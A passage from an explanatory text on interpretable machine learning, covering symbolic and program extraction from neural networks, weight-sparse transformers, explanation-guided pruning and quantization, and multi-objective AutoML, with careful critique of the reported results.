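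If the decisions don't change, the formula may be right, or the network may hardly use that step. Deleting the step altogether distinguishes these cases, so every swap needs deletion as a control. (Pruning works because many parts of a network can go without much harm.)

### Formulas for internal messages

Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, worked with graph networks, whose structure resembles Newtonian mechanics. For each pair of particles, a small network computes a *message*, which is a list of numbers. The model adds up the messages that reach a particle, and another small network turns the sum into an acceleration. If the model has learned the physics, its messages should behave like forces. The method has four steps:

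1. Train the graph network with a penalty on the size of its messages, so that most of their 100 components go unused.
2. Record the component that varies most, along with the particles' masses, charges and positions.
3. Use *symbolic regression*, a search that builds formulas out of operations such as addition and division, to fit the recorded values. Choose the formula that gains the most accuracy for its extra complexity.
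4. Replace the small network with the formula, and refit the formula's constants to the data.

Working on one internal function at a time makes the search feasible. If two functions each have a billion candidate formulas, searching for both together means considering $10^{18}$ combinations, compared with two billion formulas when searching separately.

For particles joined by springs of natural length 1, the recovered message was approximately

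$$(0.60\,\Delta x+1.36\,\Delta y)\left(1-\frac{1}{r}\right),$$

where $\Delta x$ and $\Delta y$ are the horizontal and vertical separations and $r$ is the distance. This is a fixed mixture of the two components of the spring force. One can't expect a closer match, because the network works equally well if it rotates all its messages.

In eight simulated systems, Cranmer and colleagues measured how much of the variation in the messages the true forces explained. Without a penalty, the forces explained at most 4%. With one, they explained at least 97% in six systems but less than 1% in the two with electric charges. Limiting messages to two or three components from the start raised this to at least 94% in all eight, although those networks usually predicted slightly less well. A network can therefore predict accelerations without containing anything that looks like a force, in which case there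 is no formula to find.

They then tried a problem with no known answer, which was to predict how much denser than its surroundings a clump of dark matter (a "halo") is. From a simulation with 215,854 halos, they obtained

$$\hat\delta_i=C_1+\frac{e_i}{C_2+C_3M_i},\qquad e_i=\sum_{j\neq i}\frac{C_4+M_j}{C_5+(C_6\,|r_i-r_j|)^{C_7}},$$

where $M$ is a halo's mass, $r$ its position, and $C_1$ to $C_7$ are fitted constants. Heavy neighbours count for more, and distant ones for less. The average error was 0.088, compared with 0.121 for a formula designed by hand, though the hand-made formula had only three constants to fit.

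Cranmer and colleagues also repeated the procedure without the densest 20% of halos and tested on those:

| Average error | Halos used in training | Densest halos, withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 0.063 | 0.142 |
| Formula | 0.081 | 0.089 |

The formula is much more accurate than the network for unusually dense halos, so it can usefully replace the network there even though it explains the network's predictions poorly. The difference between their errors means that their predictions differ by at least 0.053 on average. The formula's constants were also refitted to the data, so it learned partly from the true answers rather than only copying the network.

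### Programs from small recurrent networks

Some tasks need a loop that a single formula cannot express. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, extract Python programs from recurrent networks, which read a list one item at a time and update a hidden state after each item. Their method, MIPS, works as follows:

1. Train networks of different sizes and keep the smallest one that makes no mistakes on test data.
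2. Rewrite its weights in a simpler, equivalent form, and round any that are within 0.01 of a whole number.
3. Group the hidden states into clusters and label each cluster with bits or whole numbers.
4. Tabulate how the labels change with each input, and search for a short formula that reproduces the table.

For the third step, suppose the hidden state is a single number that takes the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7. The gaps are all multiples of 1.5, so the values equal 0.2 plus 1.5 times 1, 2, 4 and 5, and the network is storing those whole numbers. In a network that adds binary numbers, 10,000 recorded states formed four tight clusters, one for each combination of output digit and carry. The extracted program takes the carry and the two input digits. It outputs 1 if an odd number of these three bits are 1, and carries 1 if at least two are. Michaud and colleagues used a verification tool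 to prove that this program adds any two binary numbers correctly, which testing could not establish.

The second step, simplification, makes the extracted program much easier to read. For the sum of the last five numbers, the programs extracted with and without this step both compute the right sums. The unsimplified program keeps five variables, which start at 198, −11, −3, 483 and 0, and updates them through additions and subtractions that are hard to follow. The simplified program stores the last five numbers and adds them up.

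The benchmark had 62 tasks left after Michaud and colleagues discarded any that their networks could not learn perfectly. MIPS produced a fully correct program for 32, including binary addition, sums of the last two to seven numbers, and some simple laws of motion. It failed on addition in every base from 3 to 7, running minimums and maximums, and balanced parentheses. GPT-4 Turbo, given only examples of inputs and outputs, solved 30 tasks but failed on 13 that MIPS solved. The comparison dates from January 2024 and is weak evidence about current language models.

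MIPS fails in two main ways. Sometimes noise in the hidden states puts a few wrong entries in the table, so no short formula fits it exactly. MIPS also fails when a network stores information in continuous values that don't form clusters, as happened when the task was to find the most frequent number in a list. All these networks were small and trained specifically for extraction, so the results don't show that MIPS would work on a large network already in use.

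### Programs from transformers

Language models are *transformers*, which process text as a series of tokens (words or parts of words). In each layer, *attention heads* copy information from one token's position to another, and small networks called MLPs transform the information at each position. All these parts read from and add to the same list of numbers, where many concepts overlap, so symbolic regression has no cleanly separated variables to use.

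Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Weights to Code*, avoid this problem by changing the architecture. Their Discrete Transformer stores every intermediate result as a separate number. Each attention head learns to copy one number from one position, and each MLP typically has only two inputs. At the start of training these choices are blends of many options, and a temperature setting that falls from 10 to 0.1 gradually makes them definite. Zhang and colleagues then check whether each head copies from a fixed distance back or picks the largest or smallest value in a window, and fit a formula to each MLP. For the task of deciding whether exactly one of the last two bits is 1, the extracted program simplifies to

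$$y_t=x_t+x_{t-1}-2x_tx_{t-1}.$$

On 24 tasks with whole-number answers, the programs extracted from the Discrete Transformer were fully accurate on 20, compared with 21 for MIPS. On the other four, they scored 99% on binary addition, 98% on balanced parentheses, 67% on division by three and 2% on motion in a magnetic field. Even the 99% is a failure if the aim is to recover the algorithm, because a program that sometimes adds wrongly does not implement addition. Unlike MIPS, the Discrete Transformer can handle decimals, and it produced accurate programs for five such tasks, including a moving average. The benchmark favours the method somewhat, since Zhang and colleagues left out tasks whose rules their formula search could not express.

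They also showed how much the architecture affects the program. When the task was to output the larger of the last two numbers, the network normally did arithmetic in an MLP. Without any MLPs, it learned to copy the larger number with an attention head. An algorithm found in a specially constrained network is therefore weak evidence about how an ordinary network solves the same task.

Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, extract programs from standard transformers trained in the usual way, though each is small and learned only one task. RASP is a small language for describing what transformers compute. Its "select" operation chooses which positions to read from, "aggregate" averages the values at those positions, and other operations transform each position separately.

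The method first translates the whole transformer into a RASP program. The translation is exact if a linear operation can replace the network's normalisation steps, but it gives every path through the network its own variables, so a network with four layers and four heads per layer becomes 16,201,616 lines. The method then trains switches that remove unnecessary lines and, where possible, replaces learned tables of weights with standard ones such as "same token" or "previous position". For the task of finding the most frequent character in a string, this reduced the program to three lines, which count each character, use the counts as scores, and output the character with the highest score.

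Extraction counts as a success if the program matches the network's predictions at every scored position on at least 90% of inputs. Huang and colleagues trained networks on inputs shorter than 50 tokens and tested them on lengths of 51 to 150. The best network generalised to the longer inputs on 22 tasks, and they extracted programs for 17 of those tasks. On the other six tasks, no network generalised and every extraction failed. They conclude that networks that generalise to longer inputs often contain short programs. The normalisation assumption also holds more often for these networks, which could explain part of the difference, but pruning made little progress on the others even when the original normalisation was kept.

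A program that passes can still disagree with the network on one input in ten, and not every line is readable. The program for sorting numbers selects values larger than the current one, favoring the smallest of these, then applies a learned function that the method could not replace with a standard operation. Huang and colleagues worked out what that function does by trying sample inputs. They think a simple RASP program is unlikely to be able to express a whole language model, though parts of one might correspond to short programs.

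### Python programs for attention heads

Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, work with existing language models that nobody trained or constrained to be readable: BERT, GPT-2, TinyLlama-1.1B and Llama-3B. For each attention head they look for a program that predicts its *attention pattern*, a table $A$ in which $A_{ij}$ is the weight the head puts on token $j$ when it updates token $i$. The procedure is:

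1. Run the model on simple stories and record the pattern of each head.
2. Give another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, a summary of the strongest weights, and ask it for a Python function that predicts the pattern from the text alone.
3. Measure how well the prediction overlaps with the real pattern, show the language model its best and worst cases, and ask for one revision. Keep the better version.
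4. Pool the programs, and give each head the one with the highest overlap, even if the language model wrote it for another head.
5. Replace the heads' patterns with the programs' predictions, starting with the highest overlap, and measure how the model's performance changes.

If $\hat A$ is the predicted pattern, the overlap is

$$\text{IoU}(A,\hat A)=\frac{\sum_{i,j}\min(A_{ij},\hat A_{ij})}{\sum_{i,j}\max(A_{ij},\hat A_{ij})}.$$

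IoU stands for "intersection over union". Suppose that for one token the head puts 0.8 of its weight on the first token and 0.2 on the previous one, while the program puts everything on the first. The smaller values at each position add up to 0.8 and the larger ones to 1.2, so the IoU is 0.8/1.2, or about 0.67. The score is strict, since the program gets only 0.67 despite putting 80% of the weight in the right place.

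| Model | Heads | Mean overlap, main text | Mean overlap, appendix |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 144 | 69% | 61% |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 704 | 74% | 67% |
| Llama-3B | 672 | 79% | not reported |

Hayes and colleagues do not explain why the two sets of figures differ. BERT, whose heads can attend to both earlier and later text, had the lowest overlap. Writing the library of 1,664 programs, one per head, cost about $150, or nine cents per program.

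For 95.8% of heads in GPT-2 and 99.9% in TinyLlama, the best program was one that the language model had written for a different head. For TinyLlama, choosing from the whole library raised the mean overlap from 0.28 to 0.67. Much of the method's success therefore comes from having a large library to search.

Many of the best programs are also very simple. A substantial share of GPT-2's heads put most of their attention weight on the first token of the text, whatever it is. Hayes and colleagues compare their programs with random and uniform patterns, which are easy to beat. A single program that always selects the first token would be a harder baseline.

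They report an average increase in perplexity "as low as" 16% across GPT-2, TinyLlama and Llama-3B when 25% of the heads are replaced. (A model with a perplexity of 10 is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones, so a 16% increase would take it to 11.6.) They measured this on the same collection of stories they used to write the programs.

Replacing heads with programs of the wrong type increased perplexity by more than 1,000% before a tenth of the heads had been replaced, so the choice of program matters. Deleting the heads did far less damage. In GPT-2 and Llama-3B, deletion was still worse than using programs of the right type at every level tested, but in TinyLlama the two were indistinguishable until about a quarter of the heads had been replaced or deleted. Hayes and colleagues think the first heads replaced are mostly ones that contribute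 little to the model.

The deletion control matters even more for their claim that programs can replace 30% to 40% of heads without loss on question-answering tests. On those tests, deleting heads worked about as well as replacing them with programs until roughly half of GPT-2's heads and a third of TinyLlama's were gone. The result shows that many heads are dispensable, but for these two models it is little evidence that the programs capture what the heads do. Each test also had only 200 questions, so the standard error is about 3.5 percentage points when accuracy is near 50%, and small losses could go unnoticed.

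Even a program that perfectly reproduced a head's attention pattern would explain only part of the head, because the original weights still determine what information the head copies and how that information affects the output. If training continues after the swap, the network can also learn to bypass the program.

### Training a network with most weights at zero

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained new transformers on Python code and forced most of the weights to be zero, so that each part of the network connects to only a few others. After every training step, they kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They gradually reduced the share they kept over the first half of training, and in the sparsest models about one weight in 1,000 remained.

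To find the circuit for a task, they looked for the smallest set of parts that could do the task with every other part fixed at its average value. They used 20 tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. A circuit had to reach a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right answer. Averaged over the tasks, circuits in a sparse model had about 16 times fewer connections than those in an ordinary, *dense* model with the same loss on general Python code.

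The circuit for quotation marks has only nine connections. An early layer computes two numbers for each token. One is positive for any quotation mark, and the other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first number to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the string, where that number determines which closing mark the model predicts. The circuit's four main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, so an analyst could plausibly trace them all without knowing the task in advance.

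Gao and colleagues also tested whether the circuits were necessary. When they fixed a circuit's parts at their average values and left the rest of the network intact, the model performed severely worse on the task.

Another circuit let the researchers predict a new mistake. The model decides whether to close one bracket or two by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the text so far and checking whether the average is high enough. A long list should lower this average and make the model treat a nested list as a flat one. The complete sparse model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. This is stronger evidence than reproducing the model's answers on the original task, because the researchers didn't use the long lists to find the circuit.

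Gao and colleagues picked these examples partly because they looked simple, and each took a researcher about a day. They also caution that fixing parts at their averages is an imperfect test. The search for a small circuit selects for good performance on the task, so it could find parts that solve the task differently from the complete network. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) cites a post on the forum LessWrong with a warning in its title that such circuits "may be interpretable yet unfaithful".

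### Bridges to an existing model

A sparse model trained from scratch doesn't explain a dense model that is already in use. Gao and colleagues therefore also trained sparse models alongside a dense one, with *bridges* between them. Before each attention or MLP block $i$, an encoder $f_i$ converts the dense model's internal values $h_i^d$ into the sparse model's values $h_i^s$, and a decoder $g_i$ converts them back. The training adds three losses to the usual one for predicting the next token:

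$$\mathcal L_{\text{match}}=\sum_i \text{NMSE}\big(f_i(h_i^d),h_i^s\big)+\text{NMSE}\big(g_i(h_i^s),h_i^d\big)$$

$$\mathcal L_{d\to s}=\sum_i \text{KL}\big(y^d,\;S_i(f_i(h_i^d))\big)\qquad\qquad \mathcal L_{s\to d}=\sum_i \text{KL}\big(y^d,\;D_i(g_i(h_i^s))\big)$$

NMSE is the squared error relative to the size of the values, and KL measures how far one set of predicted probabilities is from another. $S_i$ and $D_i$ are the parts of the sparse and dense models from block $i$ onwards, and $y^d$ is the dense model's prediction.

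The matching loss makes the conversions accurate, and the other two losses make hybrids of the two models work. For $\mathcal L_{d\to s}$, the dense model processes the text up to block $i$, the encoder converts its values, and the sparse model runs the remaining blocks. The result should match the dense model's own prediction. For $\mathcal L_{s\to d}$, the sparse model runs first and the dense model runs the remaining blocks. With $L$ blocks there are $2^L$ ways of mixing the two models, and these losses cover only the mixtures that switch once.

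The published results are two preliminary experiments with four-layer models. In the first, Gao and colleagues gave the models a string that opened with a double quotation mark. They set the sparse model's value for quote type to what it would be for a single quotation mark, then used the bridge to make the corresponding change in the dense model. The dense model's probability of closing the string with a single quotation mark rose steeply. In the second, they changed a value that indicates whether a line of code should end in a colon. The dense model became more likely to predict a colon, but the effect was weaker.

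These experiments show that researchers can use a readable value in the sparse model to find a way to control the dense one. They don't establish that both models carry out the same steps, because a change can move the output in the intended direction without reproducing the dense model's mechanism. A stricter test would replace whole sections of the dense model with their sparse counterparts, on many tasks and in combinations that the training losses did not cover.

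Scale is the main obstacle. Sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability. Making a sparse model larger without adding non-zero weights improved both its performance and its readability, but Gao and colleagues could not keep circuits readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, still lists both the extra computation and this size limit as open problems.

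Gao and colleagues do not expect to train the most capable models this way, or to explain one completely. They suggest instead building a bridged sparse model for a narrow but important kind of behaviour, such as deception or refusing requests. This model would take fewer resources to build, but its circuits could still be too large for people to read without automated help.

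## Pruning and quantizing a network with the help of explanations

The sparse models that Gao and colleagues trained are easier to understand than ordinary networks but take far more computation to run. Most engineers who *prune* a network, which means removing some of its weights, want to reduce the computation it needs, whether or not anyone can understand it. They can also *quantize* it, which means storing its weights with fewer bits. An explanation of the network can help them choose what to remove or store less precisely, but it doesn't make the compressed network easier to understand.

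The crudest common way to prune is to remove the smallest weights, so that is the first baseline for any method that uses explanations.

### Sharing the output backwards

A weight's size is a poor measure of how much the network uses it. Suppose a neuron receives an input of 0.1 through a weight of 3, and an input of 2 through a weight of 0.5. The connections contribute 0.3 and 1.0, for a total of 1.3. Pruning by weight size removes the second connection and leaves 0.3, whereas removing the first would leave 1.0.

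*Layer-wise relevance propagation*, or LRP, is an attribution method that applies this comparison to a whole network. It starts with a score at the output and passes it back one layer at a time. Each neuron divides its own score, or relevance, among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed. If $a_i$ is the activity of neuron $i$, $w_{ij}$ is the weight from $i$ to $j$, and $R_j$ is the relevance of neuron $j$, the basic rule is

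$$R_{i\leftarrow j}=\frac{a_i w_{ij}}{\sum_{k}a_k w_{kj}}\,R_j,\qquad\qquad R_i=\sum_j R_{i\leftarrow j}.$$

In the example, if the neuron's relevance is 1, the first connection gets 0.3/1.3, or 0.23, and the second gets 0.77. In *ECQx*, Becking, Dreyer and colleagues (2021) compare the rule to Kirchhoff's laws for electrical circuits, because all the relevance that flows into a neuron flows out again to the layer below.

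The example shows why weight size is a poor guide to pruning, but a simpler method than relevance would also rank these connections correctly. Wanda, a popular method for pruning language models, multiplies the size of each weight by the typical size of its input, so it would give them the same scores of 0.3 and 1.0. Relevance adds the factor $R_j$, which reflects how much the receiving neuron matters to the final output. A connection that supplies 90% of the input to a neuron with relevance 0.01 scores 0.009, while one that supplies 20% of the input to a neuron with relevance 0.5 scores 0.1.

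The basic rule can produce very large shares when contributions have opposite signs. If the contributions are 1.0 and −0.9, the total is 0.1 and their shares of it are 10 and −9. *Pruning by Explaining* (Yeom, Seegerer and colleagues, 2019) therefore uses a variant that counts only positive contributions. This variant gives the second connection no relevance, although removing it would raise the neuron's total from 0.1 to 1.0. A part of the network that only suppresses other parts can thus look useless.

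### Pruning image classifiers

Yeom and colleagues prune networks for classifying images as follows:

1. Choose some reference examples.
2. Run the network on each one, set the relevance of the correct class to 1, and pass it back through the layers. Combine the scores over the examples.
3. Remove the least relevant 5% of filters. (A filter is a unit that looks for one small pattern everywhere in an image.)
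4. Retrain the network if there is enough data and computing time, then repeat from the second step until it is small enough or its accuracy falls too far.

They compared relevance with three other criteria, including weight size and a Taylor criterion, which uses gradients to estimate how much the network's loss would change if a filter were missing. The networks had learned to classify ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, before Yeom and colleagues adapted them to smaller tasks. These are some of the test accuracies in per cent, with retraining after every cut:

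| Network and task | Filters removed | Unpruned | Weight size | Taylor | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, scenes | 55% | 88.6 | 82.1 | 83.0 | 84.0 |
| VGG-16, flowers | 70% | 82.3 | 71.8 | 72.1 | 74.6 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 30% | 91.0 | 93.4 | 93.3 | 93.4 |
| ResNet-50, scenes | 55% | 88.3 | 80.2 | 80.3 | 85.4 |
| ResNet-50, sports events | 55% | 96.2 | 88.3 | 87.6 | 94.2 |
| ResNet-50, cats and dogs | 60% | 98.4 | 97.0 | 96.3 | 98.0 |

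Pruning by relevance did best throughout, though its lead on CIFAR-10 was less than a tenth of a point. But networks with the same number of filters can need different amounts of arithmetic, because filters in some layers take more than others. On the scenes task, the VGG-16 network pruned by relevance needed 49% more arithmetic per image than the one pruned by the Taylor criterion, and the ResNet-50 network needed 23% more. Someone who wants a faster network should compare the two criteria on networks that need the same amount of arithmetic, because relevance's one-point lead on VGG-16 might disappear.

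The advantage was much larger without retraining. In one experiment, Yeom and colleagues picked three ImageNet classes at random and used ten images of each to prune networks down to those classes. Relevance beat weight size by up to 27 percentage points on VGG-16, 48 on ResNet-18 and 30 on ResNet-50. Weight size is at a disadvantage here because it doesn't depend on which classes were chosen. The Taylor criterion does use the images, and relevance still beat it by up to 10, 62 and 52 points on the same networks. Retraining lets a network recover from poor cuts, so a good criterion matters most when retraining isn't possible.

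Pruning by relevance requires very few reference examples, but one per class is too few. On small artificial problems, Yeom and colleagues removed 1,000 of a network's 3,000 neurons. Pruning by weight size preserved the network best when relevance was computed from only one example per class, but pruning by relevance was better with five or more.

The two criteria worked about equally well on those problems but chose different neurons. Of the first 250 neurons to be removed by relevance, between 0.2% and 10% were also among the first 250 by weight size. Two random sets of 250 would overlap by about 8%. Such a network evidently has many different sets of neurons it can do without, so a neuron's removal doesn't show that the network never used it.

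### Deciding which weights to store precisely

Networks usually store each weight as a 32-bit number. Quantization allows only a few values, and with 16 of them each weight takes four bits. The simplest method rounds every weight to the nearest allowed value. The method that Becking and colleagues start from also prefers common values, because a file can store them in less space. For a weight $w$, it picks the allowed value $c$ that minimises

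$$(w-c)^2-\lambda\log_2 P_c,$$

where $P_c$ is the share of weights near $c$ and $\lambda$ sets how much saving space matters. Take a weight of 0.12, with 80% of weights near 0 and 5% near 0.2, and $\lambda=0.005$. The nearest value is 0.2, at a cost of 0.0064 + 0.0216 = 0.028. Zero costs 0.0144 + 0.0016 = 0.016, so the weight becomes zero.

Setting a small weight to zero is a mistake if the network relies on it. ECQx therefore also considers each weight's relevance, so that small but relevant weights are more likely to stay nonzero. The network trains throughout this process. ECQx keeps a full-precision copy of the weights, runs the quantized version, and uses the resulting errors to update the copy.

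Becking and colleagues report networks with two to five bits per weight that matched or outperformed the originals, in files up to 103 times smaller. The smallest file averages about 0.3 bits per weight, which is possible only because most weights are zero. The factor of 103 is relative to the uncompressed network, so it doesn't measure what relevance contributes. They cite compression of up to 63 times for an international standard that uses no explanations, though not necessarily on the same networks. The direct control is their own method without relevance.

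### Pruning language models

*Task-specific Compression for Multi-task Language Models using Attribution-based Pruning* (2022) uses attribution to score a language model's neurons on examples of one task, then removes the lowest-scoring neurons in each layer without retraining. It reports better results than other pruning methods in most cases.

*Attribution-guided Pruning for Compression, Circuit Discovery, and Targeted Correction in LLMs* (Hatefi, Dreyer and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for pruning individual weights. The method follows Wanda's approach but replaces its score with relevance, averaged over the reference texts. The paper reports substantially smaller Llama and OPT models with minimal loss of performance. The method mainly reduces storage, because zeros scattered among the weights do little to speed up computation on current hardware.

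The reference texts determine what survives pruning. Hatefi and colleagues use general text, such as Wikipedia articles, to make a smaller all-purpose model. When they use examples of a single task instead, pruning leaves a circuit for that task. To remove an unwanted behaviour such as abusive replies, they score the weights on both abusive and general text, then prune the weights that matter much more for the abusive text.

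A poor choice of reference texts can greatly reduce a pruned model's accuracy. In *Revisiting Large Language Model Pruning using Neuron Semantic Attribution*, Ding, Sun and colleagues (2025) pruned an OPT model of about seven billion weights with Wanda, which also needs reference texts. Depending on the texts used, the pruned model correctly classified 77% or 55% of Yelp reviews as positive or negative, compared with about 50% for guessing.

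Ding and colleagues use explanations only after pruning, to find out what it damaged. They identify neurons that respond strongly to the words that matter for a task and check whether they still do after pruning. In Llama-2, one neuron's response to the word "badly" fell from 0.21 to 0.008. This drop plausibly explains the errors on reviews, but restoring the neuron and checking whether accuracy recovers would test this better.

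### Whether attribution protects reasoning

Two papers seem to disagree about whether attribution can protect a language model's ability to reason in steps. Sheth, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *Pruning via Causal Attribution Preserves Reasoning Performance in Large Language Models* that it can. Mishra (2026) finds in *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* that the importance scores are easy to get wrong. Both measure importance by *ablation*, switching off one attention head at a time and recording how much the model's loss rises.

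| | Sheth and colleagues | Mishra |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B | Four related to Qwen2.5, with 1.5 or 7 billion weights |
| Test questions | Mathematics, general knowledge, science | Mathematics |
| Parts removed | Single weights | Whole attention heads |
| Main comparison | Ablation scores against Wanda | Ablation scores measured in different ways |
| Repeats | None reported | Five for the small models, three for the large |

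Sheth and colleagues turn each head's score into a factor between 1 and 10, multiply the size of every weight in that head by the factor, and remove the weights with the smallest products. The other layers, the MLPs, have no heads, so their weights get the average factor of the heads in the same layer. The table below gives some of the accuracies in per cent, with Wanda's first and theirs second:

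| Weights removed | Llama-3, mathematics | Llama-3, science | Mistral, science |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.5 | 81.1 | 55.2 |
| 10% | 59.5 / 71.5 | 68.7 / 74.2 | 34.0 / 34.2 |
| 20% | 72.1 / 65.4 | 43.9 / 70.8 | 34.9 / 33.4 |
| 50% | 1.7 / 0.5 | 8.5 / 30.1 | 44.7 / 52.6 |

Their method beat Wanda in nine of the twelve comparisons with 10% or 20% of weights removed. On Mistral, though, none of the six differences was larger than 1.5 points, so the evidence comes mainly from Llama-3, where the results are erratic. With Wanda, Llama-3 scored 12.6 points higher in mathematics with 20% of its weights removed than with 10%, a difference as large as the 12-point lead their method had at 10%. Oddly, Mistral did better at science with 50% of its weights removed than with 10%.

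The scoring may explain some of this. Sheth and colleagues scored only a final line in a fixed format, so a model that reasoned correctly but worded that line differently got no credit. After their method removed half of its weights, Llama-3 scored 6.9% on yes/no questions, where guessing would get about half right, so it must usually have failed to answer in the required form. Some of the other differences could also reflect how well the pruned models follow instructions.

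Mishra asks which words the loss should cover. The final answer is a poor choice because a model that reasons in steps has normally stated it before the final line and can easily repeat it. In all four models, the loss on the answer was at most 0.0036, which corresponds to a probability of about 99.6% for each correct token, so there was almost nothing for an ablation to affect. In the two models trained on a stronger model's reasoning, one head accounted for at least 96% of the total importance, so the ranking of the other heads was nearly arbitrary.

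Mishra then pruned each model using scores based on either the answer or the reasoning. With about an eighth of the heads removed, the reasoning scores preserved 27.6 more points of accuracy than the answer scores in one small model (95% interval 18.8 to 37.3) and 32.2 more in the other (26.4 to 38.6). The differences for the larger models were −1.1 and 20.5, with intervals too wide to support a conclusion from either. Pruning by weight size did far worse than pruning by the reasoning scores, leaving one small model with an accuracy of 1.2%. Mishra made these comparisons at a level of pruning where even the better scores had halved accuracy, so the results show which score ranks heads better, but none of the pruned models would be much use.

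The papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Mishra checked the method of Sheth and colleagues and notes that it doesn't score an answer that follows the model's own reasoning, so the main fault he describes doesn't apply to it. Both papers find that perplexity is a poor substitute for accuracy. In one of Mishra's larger models, the version pruned with the answer scores was 20.5 points less accurate on average but had the lower loss on the reasoning text. Mishra's evidence on the narrower question is better because it includes repeated runs and error margins. The claim that ablation scores beat Wanda depends on one model and single runs.

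Two of Mishra's other findings matter for methods that score smaller parts. First, removing a single MLP neuron changed the loss by less than rounding errors can, and rankings of single neurons from two halves of the data were unrelated. Rankings agreed well only for groups of about 100 neurons. Second, in all 50 such groups, the effects of removing each neuron separately summed to a slight improvement, but removing the whole group did harm in 45. Mishra didn't test LRP, and pruning can succeed without a correct score for every weight as long as the removed weights are harmless together. But these findings are a reason to doubt claims that a particular neuron or weight is unimportant.

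Mishra also tried to isolate neurons that matter for reasoning but not for other text, by subtracting each neuron's score on other text from its score on reasoning. Removing the top 1% of neurons by this difference raised the loss by 0.42, compared with 0.70 for the top 1% by the plain score. An engineer who used the difference to choose which neurons to protect would therefore protect the wrong ones. Hatefi and colleagues similarly subtract scores to remove abusive behaviour. Abusive text may be easier to separate from general text than reasoning is, but to show this they would need to test what else the model loses.

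### What average accuracy hides

A compressed network can keep nearly the same average accuracy and still become much less accurate for a small group. Suppose 3% of the bank's applicants are self-employed, and pruning lowers the network's accuracy on them from 85% to 65%. If its accuracy on everyone else stays the same, overall accuracy falls by only 0.6 points.

Averaging relevance over reference examples makes this more likely. A neuron with a relevance of 0.5 for self-employed applicants and zero for everyone else has an average of 0.015 over typical applicants. A neuron with a relevance of 0.02 for everybody ranks above it, so the engineer removes the specialised neuron first. This effect may sometimes be useful. Yeom and colleagues found that light pruning raised accuracy on some tasks, and they suggest that it had removed filters for ImageNet classes that those tasks didn't contain.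 But neurons that matter only to a rare group can have similarly low average relevance, so the method can remove them too. The bank can include more self-employed applicants in the reference set, or score each group separately and keep any neuron that matters to one of them. It should also test the pruned network on each group.

Hooker and colleagues examined bias in compressed models in 2020, and later work has covered fairness, toxicity and the recall of facts. In *Don't Go Breaking My LLM*, Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues (2026) also examined whether explanations of the model remain faithful and whether its confidence remains justified. They removed up to 16 attention layers, one at a time, from five language models with 32 or 36 layers and tested them on eight datasets. They removed the layers whose output was most similar to their input, since such layers change little, and didn't use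 explanations to choose them.

One way to test an explanation is to delete the words it ranks as most important and measure how far the model's confidence in its answer falls. A large fall suggests that the model depended on those words. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages, removing eight layers from Llama-2 lowered its accuracy only from 77.7% to 76.5%, but the average fall in confidence shrank from 0.28 to 0.11. Llama-3 was less predictable. Removing one layer left its accuracy practically unchanged and reduced the fall in confidence from 0.38 to 0.09, but with four layers removed the fall was 0.34.

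In the study, explanations became less faithful after pruning in 67 of 80 combinations of model, dataset and attribution method. This count may overstate the damage, because pruning also tended to make the models less confident, and a less confident model's confidence can't fall as far when words are removed. The study also tested only 200 examples per dataset.

The explanations matched the words that human annotators had marked almost as well as before, so a person who judges explanations by whether they look sensible would probably not notice the change. This comparison is rough because it used few examples and the annotators often disagreed.

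A model's confidence is *calibrated* if, for example, the model is right in 90% of the cases where its confidence is 90%. Calibration got worse in 31 of 40 combinations of model and dataset, sometimes while accuracy held steady, though it improved for the two Qwen models on reviews and tweets. With a worse-calibrated network, a bank that automatically approves loans above 90% confidence and sends the rest to staff would approve the wrong applications, even if the network's yes/no answers were as accurate as before.

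Tropeano and colleagues recommend measuring both properties after each cut and stopping when either worsens too much. They know of no study that compares pruning methods this way, so it is an open question whether a network pruned with the help of explanations remains easier to explain than one pruned without them.

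## Automating the search for accurate and readable models

An analyst who builds a readable model has to choose its type, its size, its interactions and perhaps a teacher model. AutoML programs make choices like these by fitting many candidates and keeping the one that predicts best on held-out data. When accuracy is the only goal, they rarely return a readable model, because combining several large models usually predicts slightly better than any small one. The analyst can add readability as a second goal, but then has to define a numerical measure of it. The program will find models that score higher on this measure, including some that nobody would call readable.

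### Two scores and a front

Suppose a search for the bank has produced three trees. One has 6 leaves and is right on 84% of loans, another has 12 leaves and is right on 86%, and the third has 15 leaves and is right on 85%. The 12-leaf tree *dominates* the 15-leaf tree because it is both smaller and more accurate. The 6-leaf tree is smaller than the 12-leaf tree but less accurate, so neither dominates the other. Both belong to the *Pareto front*, the set of models that no other candidate dominates. A search with two goals returns this front, and a person chooses from it.

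The search space can contain only readable models, or it can contain an opaque type of model along with constraints that make it simpler. *Multi-Objective Optimization of Performance and Interpretability of Tabular Supervised Machine Learning Models* (Schneider, Bischl and Thomas, 2023) takes the second approach with XGBoost. Its program, EAGGA, sorts the features into groups, one of which holds the features that the model ignores. Features in any other group can interact only with each other. The program can also make a group *monotone*, meaning that raising one of its features can only push the prediction in one direction. A bank might require this for missed payments, so that missing another one never improves an application.

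Each candidate gets four scores: its AUC, the share of features it uses, the share of pairs that interact, and the share of features without a monotone constraint. Grouping features makes the search manageable because the program does not have to decide separately on each pair, of which a dataset with 72 features has 2,556. It also makes the search coarser. If income may interact with loan size, and loan size with time in the job, all three features go into one group and count as three interacting pairs, including income and time in the job.

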